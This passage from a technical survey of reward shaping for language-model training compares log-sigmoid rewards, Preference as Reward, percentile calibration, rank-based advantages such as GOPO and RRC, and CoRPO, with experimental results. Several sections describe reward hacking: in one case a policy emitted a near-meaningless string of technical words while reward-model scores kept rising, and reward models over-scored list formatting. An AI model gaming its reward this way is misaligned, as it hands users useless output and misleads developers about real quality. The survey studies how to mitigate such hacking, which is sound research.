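B now wins, although A has the highest raw sum of the two reward-model scores. A's large lead in helpfulness can raise its helpfulness probability only to 100%, which isn't enough to make up for its low safety probability. If A's safety score fell to −10, its combined probability would drop to about 0.005% and it would come last. When each signal was converted to z-scores, the same fall left A in third place.

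The independence assumption applies to a given prompt and response. Helpful responses may be less safe in general, but for any particular response, whether annotators judge it helpful must not change the odds that they judge it safe. The paper's second example does not need this assumption, because the balanced response is good on both properties at least 80% of the time and the other at most 45%, however the two judgments are related. The assumption matters in closer cases. A response with a 70% chance of being good on each property is good on both 49% of the time if the judgments are independent, and anywhere from 40% to 70% of the time otherwise.

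Independence clearly fails when two signals measure the same thing. Adding a copy of the safety model squares the safety probability, which doubles safety's weight in the sum. In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related case with three reward models that all predict overall preference. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the transformed sum picked the response people preferred 56.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for an average of normalized scores. On a benchmark from outside that data, the sum scored 59.5% and the average 58.9%. The best of the three models did better alone than either combination, with 60.4% on Chatbot Arena and 60.2% on the outside benchmark.

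Using a logical AND is also a choice about values. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *InfAlign* that it heavily penalizes poor performance on any one property. That suits combining safety with helpfulness better than combining correctness with a pleasant style, because a developer may want a correct answer even if it reads badly.

OpenAI used a similar rule to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1:

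$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A response that severely violates the safety policy gets $s = 0$ and earns no reward, however helpful it is. A borderline violation gets an intermediate value, so $s$ reflects severity, unlike the probability of beating a reference. A refusal that offers safe alternatives can still earn a high reward, because the helpfulness score counts indirect help.

The product of two scores and the sum of their logarithms rank responses identically but space them differently. Moving both scores from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the product but 1.39 to the sum of logarithms. In a controlled comparison, OpenAI's method made the model more helpful than training that rewarded correct refusals, and safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The two methods differed in their example responses as well as their rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying.

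### Choosing the reference response

The references take the place of weights, since raising a property's reference makes that property matter more and lowering it makes it matter less. If the helpfulness reference in the running example scored 8 instead of 3, B's chance on helpfulness would fall to 1.8% and A's only to 73%, so A would win. A would also win if the safety reference dropped from 0 to −3, because all four responses would then look safe enough.

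Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but within the model's reach. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". Such a refusal would be too easy to beat for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. When they combined the two properties, they used lower references because meeting both goals at once is harder. They used the medians for best-of-N sampling, and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning.

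Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected of a constant shift. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score gave worse results than using raw scores. The curve then flattens at a raw score of about 0, which is an arbitrary level on every prompt.

The main experiments used a small PaLM 2 model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the model was trained for only one of these properties, the transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the starting policy. At similar distances, fewer responses had very low or very high scores. The model also formatted answers as lists and told users to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

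When both properties were combined, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling. It did so even when the policy had barely moved from the starting model. Reward hacking is limited there, so the AND effect probably accounts for that part of the gain. However, the test favoured the transformed sum, because a response counted as a win only if it exceeded the starting model's median on both properties, which is close to what the transformed sum maximizes. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

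Evidence from model evaluation suggests that the reference should be neither too strong nor too weak. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 language models by having judges compare each one with a single reference model, and tried every model as the reference. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others. Using the mid-level Gemma 3 27B as the reference produced a ranking much closer to the one from comparing every pair, with a rank correlation of 0.96 against 0.82 for o3. The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. In training, the policy also improves, so a middling reference gradually becomes a weak one.

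### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the chance itself as the reward, without the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages over $M$ reference responses from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" argues that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The reward it proposes, Preference As Reward (PAR), always lies between 0 and 1. PAR rises fastest where a response scores the same as the reference response, which is roughly where training starts.

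The following table shows how much each method pays for the same increase of nine percentage points in the chance of beating a single reference:

| Improvement | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2.40 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 50% to 59% | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With PAR, every percentage-point increase in probability adds the same reward, whereas with the log-sigmoid, equal proportional increases add the same reward. The log-sigmoid therefore puts the most weight on improving the worst responses. Adding PAR rewards does not work as a logical AND, because probabilities of 100% and 0% give the same total as 50% and 50%. Fu and colleagues tested PAR with a single reward model, so their results do not cover combined rewards.

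The experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and makes choices more likely when they lead to more reward than the critic predicted. The results below are from the November 2026 version of the paper and were measured after one pass through the training prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged each model's answers against the starting model's, and the win rates are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a separate conversation test scored from 0 to 10.

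| Method | What it does | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | 50.00% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unshaped | Uses the raw score | 0.10% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardized | Subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped | Keeps scores within one standard deviation of a running mean | 0.00% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
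| Min-max | Rescales scores to 0–1 with a running minimum and maximum | 66.98% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | Uses the 85th percentile as reference | 47.56% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | Uses the chance of beating reference responses | 70.81% | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.67% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| ODIN | Trains separate length and quality scores and uses only quality | 0.00% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
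| Regularized | Adds a penalty when training the reward model | 0.00% | 1.45 | 1,868 |

The failures were extreme cases of reward hacking. During training on unshaped rewards, one model answered a request for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace with a nearly meaningless string of technical and space-related words. The reward model's scores kept rising while the win rate fell.

The shape of PAR's curve may not have produced the whole gain in this comparison. Min-max rescaling is linear at any given moment, yet it came within four percentage points of PAR. Both methods keep rewards between 0 and 1, and every run used the same weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. Shrinking the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as strengthening the penalty, so part of the gain may come from staying closer to the starting model. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient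 from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with unshaped rewards. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods across many penalty strengths.

A longer run gives better evidence for the curve. During a second pass through the prompts, the win rates of min-max and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays near its peak for longer, so the exact point at which training stops matters less.

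One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. A sigmoid without any reference did substantially worse, consistent with the earlier result for the log-sigmoid. To check whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, the researchers compared them with the policy's win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The win rate rose with the predicted probability up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that, so a prediction of 99% may be unreliable. PAR limits the effect of such errors on the reward, because going from 80% to 99% can add no more than 0.19.

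### Why GRPO benefits less

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with unshaped rewards on four models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO, unshaped training reduced the win rate of Gemma2-9B to zero, while PAR remained stable. With GRPO, which has no critic, the differences were much smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unshaped win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, and PAR's ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, unshaped training finished slightly ahead, at 84% against PAR's 81%.

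The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that PAR helps largely by stabilizing the critic. Very large rewards vary more and are harder to predict, and a critic that predicts poorly causes erratic updates. Results with Advantage Actor–Critic, a simpler method that also has a critic, partly support this hypothesis. Training without reward shaping collapsed on both Gemma models and PAR prevented the collapse, but Llama and Qwen were stable without PAR.

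Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which can undo the levelling-off. Suppose a group has two responses, with chances of 99% and 99.9%. PAR reduces the difference to 0.009, but GRPO then gives them advantages of −1 and 1, as it would with raw scores. In larger groups, the curve still narrows the gaps among the best responses when others are much worse. The experiments do not separate the effect of this division from the effect of having no critic.

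### Replacing scores with percentiles

PAR and the log-sigmoid both rely on the size of the reward model's gaps. If a model's scores were twice as large, a 73% chance would become 88%. Quantile calibration, which Balashankar and colleagues use in *InfAlign*, avoids this dependence by replacing each score with its percentile among the starting model's responses to the same prompt:

$$q(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

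Suppose four sampled responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4. A new response with a score of 3.5 beats three of them, so its percentile is 75%. If a monotone transformation changed the 4 to 400 and left the other scores alone, the percentile would still be 75%. Quantile calibration therefore uses only ordinal information within a prompt. PAR approaches the same percentile as all the score gaps grow very large, because each sigmoid approaches 0 or 1. The word "calibration" is slightly misleading, because the method does not check scores against people's choices.

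Percentiles nevertheless put all prompts on one scale. When ties are rare, the percentiles of the starting model's responses to any prompt are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A percentile of 90% always means that the reward model scores the response above nine in ten of the starting model's responses to that prompt. Maximizing the average percentile therefore maximizes the policy's win rate against the starting model, according to the reward model's scores.

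*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses this common percentile scale to decide how long to keep sampling responses. The method can subtract the same penalty per second of waiting on every task, whereas subtracting such a penalty from a raw Bradley–Terry score has no clear meaning.

However, the common scale comes from a convention, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem still applies. In their example of a drug dose and a cover letter, moving from the median response to the best one would count equally on both prompts, even if the developer cared more about one than the other.

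In practice, developers estimate the percentile from a sample of responses. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt. Their error bound gives a 95% probability that all the estimated percentiles for a prompt are within about 14 percentage points of the true ones. In tests with PaLM 2 models, training on percentiles gave higher win rates than other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness at similar distances from the starting model. It matched them on summarization and performed about as well as GRPO.

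Developers can also transform the percentile $q$ to suit how the model will be used. For best-of-4 sampling after training, where only the best of four responses matters, a reward of $e^{10q}$ worked well. It makes the step from the 90th to the 100th percentile worth about 55 times the step from the 50th to the 60th. To resist attackers who keep sampling until they get a harmful response, the researchers used $-e^{-10q}$, which gives the most weight to differences among the lowest percentiles. These rewards improved the relevant win rates by 3 to 8%. Their spacing comes from the intended use of the model, not from how strongly annotators preferred one response to another.

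One of the paper's experiments is harder to interpret. The researchers added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the rejected response had the word instead. Calibrated models were more accurate, but calibration preserves order, so it cannot by itself change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, except by creating ties. The gain must come from some other difference between the models, such as how they were trained.

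### Percentiles in offline training

Percentiles also simplify training on a fixed set of responses. The best policy under a KL penalty includes a normalizing constant for each prompt, which is usually too hard to compute. DPO avoids it by comparing two responses, so that the constant cancels. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, observe that if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant is the same for every prompt:

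$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

Their method, QRPO, can therefore learn from single responses. The researchers compared it with DPO and with REBEL, which learns from the difference between two raw scores. The table gives length-corrected win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark:

| Model and training data | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
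| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO did better than REBEL in all four settings, so discarding the raw gaps did not hurt performance. However, REBEL also learns from pairs while QRPO learns from single responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using percentiles instead of gaps.

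Percentiles stop being informative when the training responses are much better than the starting model's, because nearly all the percentiles are then close to 100%. This happened with Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model. One reference response worked almost as well as many, even though with only one, the percentile just records whether the training response beat that sample. When the training responses came from the starting model itself, adding reference responses steadily improved the results.

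### When every response is poor

A percentile shows how a response compares with the starting model's other attempts, but not how good any of them are. Suppose a coding model's programs pass between 0 and 10% of the tests on one problem and between 90 and 100% on another. The best program on each problem gets a percentile near 100, and the worst gets one near 0. If all the responses to a medical question are dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a top percentile.

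Converting rewards to percentiles discards useful information when the rewards already have a common meaning across prompts, such as the share of tests passed. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* notes that using percentiles for such rewards optimizes performance relative to other responses on each prompt, whereas using the original rewards optimizes average accuracy.

With pass-or-fail checks, the result depends on how ties are counted. The formula above gives half credit for ties, so a correct answer is worth exactly 0.5 more than a wrong one on every prompt. This preserves the original reward apart from its unit and zero. QRPO's formula gives full credit for ties, so the difference becomes $c$, the share of the starting model's answers to that prompt that are correct. A correct answer is then worth only 0.01 more than a wrong one on a problem the model solves 1% of the time, but 0.9 more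 on a problem it solves 90% of the time.

Comparing responses with a fixed reference response keeps some of the information that percentiles lose. Suppose the reference is a canned refusal, and on one prompt the worst response beats it on safety 1% of the time and the best beats it 10% of the time. On another prompt, the worst beats it 90% of the time and the best 99%. Percentiles put the same distance between worst and best on both prompts. The log-sigmoid reward separates them by 2.30 on the first prompt and 0.10 on the second, so training concentrates on the first prompt, where the responses are unsafe.

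## What changes when a model is trained on ranks alone?

Training on ranks discards the gaps between scores, but other methods also discard some of the information in a reward signal. The table below lists, for each method, the changes to a single signal that don't affect the method's result. Each of these changes can differ from prompt to prompt.

| Method | Changes that make no difference | Effect of doubling every score |
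|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Any strictly increasing transformation | None |
| Rank-based advantages | Any strictly increasing transformation | None |
| GRPO | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive constant | None |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | Adding a constant | Doubles every advantage |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | Adding a constant | Same as halving $\beta$ |

GRPO pipelines often include a KL penalty too, but they apply it after standardizing the rewards, so the reward's unit doesn't affect how strongly the penalty restrains the policy.

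### Evenly spaced advantages

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, introduced Group Ordinal Policy Optimization in February 2026. GOPO keeps GRPO's training objective and replaces only the advantage. The best response in a group gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the response's rank, with 1 for the best. In a group of eight, neighbouring responses are always 0.57 apart. For the helpfulness scores in the running example, the two methods give these advantages:

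| Response | Helpfulness | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| B | 4 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | −0.56 | −0.67 |
| D | 2 | −0.93 | −2.00 |

Training on helpfulness would make B less likely under GRPO and more likely under GOPO. GRPO favours responses above the group's mean, which A's high score has raised, while GOPO favours those above the median. If a response beats a share $p$ of the policy's current responses, its expected GOPO advantage is

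$$2 - 4(1-p) = 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

GOPO therefore rewards a response's percentile, like quantile calibration, but measures it against the current policy instead of the starting one.

Choi and colleagues argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, they are more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. This argument is weakest for near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of annotators would pick the higher-scoring response. A small gap therefore indicates that the order is doubtful, but GOPO ignores the size of the gap. If four responses score 9, 4.01, 4.00 and 3.99, GRPO gives the last three almost identical advantages of about −0.58. GOPO gives them 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so it separates near-ties as strongly as clear differences.

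Ties need an extra rule because the formula gives every response its own rank. With pass-or-fail rewards, breaking ties arbitrarily would make some correct answers more likely and others less likely. Giving tied responses the average of their advantages would avoid this.

### How much does ranking explain?

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses each, scored by an existing reward model. GPT-5 then compared the responses of GOPO and GRPO models on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and the majority of the criteria decided the winner. In comparisons after equal numbers of training steps, GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62%. The averages over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures were:

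| Model | Summarization | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 53% |

GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. On summarization with the 8-billion-parameter model, it needed 100 steps instead of 200. In the summarization and chat runs, GPT-5 preferred these earlier GOPO models to the final GRPO models 50–53% of the time, so the two were about equally good. Training on ranks raised validation reward faster than training on z-scores did, even though validation reward is an average of raw scores, a cardinal measure.

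However, GOPO also makes larger updates. The mean squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO, but in GOPO it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

or 1.71 for eight responses. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the random part of the update's squared size grows by the same factor. They also report that GOPO moves away from the starting model faster, and they connect this to its faster learning.

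A developer could get advantages of that size without ranks by multiplying GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{1.71}$, or about 1.31. Like GOPO, this would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, not at equal update sizes or equal distances from the starting model. They also stopped training the larger models when GOPO reached a set KL divergence, when GRPO would usually have moved less far from the starting model. The results therefore support GOPO as a complete method but do not show how much of the gain comes from ranking.

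If larger updates fully explained GOPO's lead, that lead should shrink as GRPO catches up. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's average win rate on summarization did fall, from 55% in the first half of training to 51% in the second. On chat, it rose from 51% to 54%.

### Rewards from wins

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) builds rewards from the verdicts of a trained judge. Developers usually ask such a judge to compare a response with a reference response, and use the probability it assigns to the verdict "A" as the reward. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning largely determines the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and gives little information about how much better one response is than the other. In a related test with a judge that rated single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

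RRC (Ranking-based Reward Construction) uses only the judge's verdicts. In one version, the judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response earns a reward of 0.1 per win. In the other, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of anchor responses that the model wrote before reinforcement learning, and the response earns 0.1 for each anchor it beats. The judge can also vote several times on each pair, and the majority decides the winner.

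Using eight anchors saves comparisons only in larger groups. With eight responses, comparing each one with every anchor takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair of responses takes 28. With 32 responses, the anchors take 256 comparisons and the pairs take 496.

Comparisons within a group can form cycles. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 8 votes to 0, B to C by 7 to 1, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so counting wins would give all three the same reward. Wang and colleagues instead use the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Here that order is A, B, C, which contradicts six. The rule can also combine rankings from several sources.

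Finding the best order is slow for large groups, so RRC uses an approximation. It first fixes the pair with the most lopsided vote, here A over B, and then B over C. Together these imply A over C, so the method discards the 5–3 vote for C over A. The final rewards are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. Removing this adjustment lowered the score on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark by 0.6 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

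The main experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before answering:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 55.4% |
| Bradley–Terry score | 33.2% | 7.4% | 52.7% |
| Judge's probability, with reasoning | 35.8% | 7.8% | 51.4% |
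| Judge's probability, without reasoning | 35.1% | 8.0% | 52.9% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 55.1% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 55.4% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.2% | 56.9% |

The last row's headline gains, from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, are measured against the best probability-based result on each benchmark, so they include the benefit of extra votes. Without those votes, anchors still gained 3.6 and 3.0 points. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, the anchor method with one vote merely avoided the decline that the other rewards caused.

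### Do win counts recover strength?

When comparisons within a group are consistent, the win counts of eight responses are always 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The best response gets one more win than the second whether it is slightly or vastly better. The counts therefore don't reflect how much better a response is, though Wang and colleagues argue that they do because a much better response should beat more opponents. Their published algorithm also assigns rewards from the final order, so the spacing stays the same even when the original verdicts contain cycles.

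After GRPO standardizes RRC's rewards, they equal GOPO's advantages divided by 1.31, so larger advantages cannot explain RRC's gains. But RRC's experiments changed the source of the judgments as well as the spacing of the rewards, and none of them converted the Bradley–Terry model's scores into ranks. GOPO's experiments kept the reward model fixed but changed the size of the advantages, so neither set of experiments isolates the effect of discarding the gaps between scores.

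The numbers of anchors that responses beat can be unevenly spaced. Suppose eight anchors have true values of 1 through 8, and four responses have values of 8.5, 4.5, 4.4 and 0.5. The responses beat 8, 4, 4 and 0 anchors, so the two with nearly equal values get the same score. However, a response with a value of 100 would also beat only eight anchors. The reward estimates a response's percentile among the starting model's responses, and the gaps between rewards depend on where the anchors lie.

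Majority voting also discards the size of each win, since 5–3 and 8–0 both count as one win. To test whether finer information helps, Wang and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over repeated comparisons with a reference response. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and the same number of judge calls for each method, this scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.8% for majority votes against the reference and 36.4% for wins within the group. Summing vote shares over every opponent in the group would have been a more direct test, because it differs from counting wins within the group only in whether margins count.

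Much of the benefit of training on ranks may come from letting the judge compare responses. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *GRRM* that judges often give several translations the same top score when they rate them one at a time. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose scores are all identical. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all the candidate translations together, its average ranking accuracy rose from 56% to 70%. On a harder set with idioms and slang, it rose from 51% to 89%. False ties counted as errors, so part of this increase comes from distinguishing translations that had been wrongly tied. The judge still gave each translation a numerical score, so a developer can benefit from comparison without reducing the scores to ranks.

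RRC also adds a reward of 1 for using the required format when the policy writes out its reasoning. The ranking reward for a group of eight ranges only from 0 to 0.7, so a format error lowers the total reward more than falling from first place to last does. Wang and colleagues found that performance declined when they raised the value of a win from 0.1 to more than 1, and they suggest that large rewards make training unstable. But GRPO cancels any multiplier applied to all the rewards, so in runs with the format reward, performance more likely declined because the ranking reward outweighed it. A developer who adds another reward to a ranking reward therefore has to choose their relative sizes, even if the judgments behind the ranking are purely ordinal.

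### When a correct order teaches slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses that the policy is likely to produce:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

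Accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in the right order, depends only on ordinal information. Variance depends on the gaps.

The effect is easy to see with two responses. Suppose the policy picks the better one with probability $p$, and training adjusts the log-odds of that choice. The average reward then rises with the log-odds at a rate of

$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

At $p = 0.5$, a reward gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25 and a gap of 0.001 gives a slope of 0.00025. Both reward models rank the responses perfectly, but the policy learns 1,000 times more slowly from the one with the smaller gap.

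Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound for language models in general. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

$$C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on the required improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training.

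A second theorem shows that an accurate reward model does not guarantee fast improvement. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but produces the same improvement quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than all the others. The theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, and exact calculation of each update. For best-of-N, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, as one would expect from the first row of the invariance table.

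The experiments tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five other reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A compressed version of the true reward multiplied its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
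| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the data), training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking.

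Across the reward models, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation with variance was weaker in three other setups, at 0.26 to 0.41. High variance is harmful if the reward model ranks responses in the wrong order. In a test of four public reward models on Pythia-1B, the one with the highest variance had the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses. Training on it raised its own score the most and the true reward the least.

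### What normalization can repair

GRPO would have completely undone the compression in the Pythia-2.8B experiment, because its z-scores do not depend on the reward's unit. Razin and colleagues instead used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They normalized the rewards with one standard deviation for all prompts, which left the rewards for half of the prompts compressed. They ran GRPO only with public reward models, so their experiments do not show how GRPO would perform with the compressed reward.

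Training on ranks can correct distortions that GRPO cannot. In the earlier example with scores of 9, 4.01, 4.00 and 3.99, the 9 makes the differences among the other three almost vanish under GRPO. GOPO can still teach the policy to distinguish them if the reward model has their order right.

Whether rescaling helps depends on why the gaps between rewards are small. It recovers a useful signal if the reward model simply scores on a small scale, but mostly amplifies errors if the model can barely distinguish the responses. Suppose two responses differ in true value by a tenth of the standard deviation of the error in each score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the reward model orders the responses correctly only 52.8% of the time. In a group of two, both GRPO and GOPO would then favor the worse response at full strength 47.2% of the time. Razin and colleagues also warn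 that multiplying rewards amplifies noise in the estimated update, and scaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

Neither method can learn from a response that the policy never produces. If an excellent response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it appears about once in 1,250 groups of eight. In the other groups, normalization can only magnify differences among ordinary responses. For the same reason, the best reward model depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can separate one policy's likely responses well but barely separate another's.

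### When every response is bad

Rank-based advantages don't measure how good a group of responses is overall. In a group of eight, GOPO raises the probability of the top four even if all eight are wrong. GRPO has a similar problem because it compares each response with the group's mean.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models that judge which of two answers to a coding or mathematics question is correct. A correct verdict earned 0.5 or 1 depending on confidence, and a wrong one earned −1 or −2. Suppose seven of eight verdicts earn −1 and one earns −2. The mean is −1.125, so each verdict that earned −1 has an advantage of 0.125 before division by the standard deviation, even though it is wrong. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were wrong but had positive advantages.

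Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), sets a minimum for the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \max(r_{\min},\, \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward for an acceptable response. With $r_{\min}=0$, the seven verdicts get −1 and the eighth gets −2. If all eight verdicts earned −1, GRPO would give each an advantage of 0, while CoRPO would still give each −1. Once the group's mean exceeds the threshold, the responses compete with each other as before.

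Garg and colleagues argue that a failed response should never have a positive advantage. But a baseline that does not depend on the response has no effect on the average direction of a simple policy update, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 0.$$

Making the least bad response more likely can also improve on the alternatives in the group. The baseline matters because each step uses only a few samples. If they all have negative advantages, training shifts probability toward responses outside the sample, whereas a group-mean baseline concentrates it on the least bad responses in the sample.

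The experiments trained Qwen3-8B separately on coding and mathematics. The average accuracy over 16 attempts was:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject used in training and very slightly better on the other. It also learned more slowly on hard problems. Halfway through the coding run, it solved 75.6% of the hard coding problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO solved 80.9% and GRPO 81.7%.

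Like the conditional length reward, CoRPO needs a score whose absolute level is meaningful. The number of wins against fixed anchors could be such a score, but RRC loses the level when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Eight responses that each beat one or two anchors can get the same advantages as eight responses that each beat seven or eight anchors. A developer could preserve the difference by using CoRPO's baseline with a threshold of, say, four wins, but the anchors would then have to be good enough to serve as a standard.

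## Can scores from different judges be put on one scale?

Developers can put judges' scores on one scale by fitting them to human ratings, but rescaling does not correct a judge's mistakes about which response is better, or any errors that several judges share.

### How judges use a scale

Two judges can agree about a response's quality and still score it differently because one is more lenient. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 judge configurations (combinations of model, prompt and training) with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The ratings ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 or higher meant the response was usable without edits. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses in the test set, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Most judges were harsher than the workers, by a median of 1.18 points. Claude Opus 4.7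 was the harshest, averaging 3.23 points below the workers, and two fine-tuned judges scored about 1.2 points above them.

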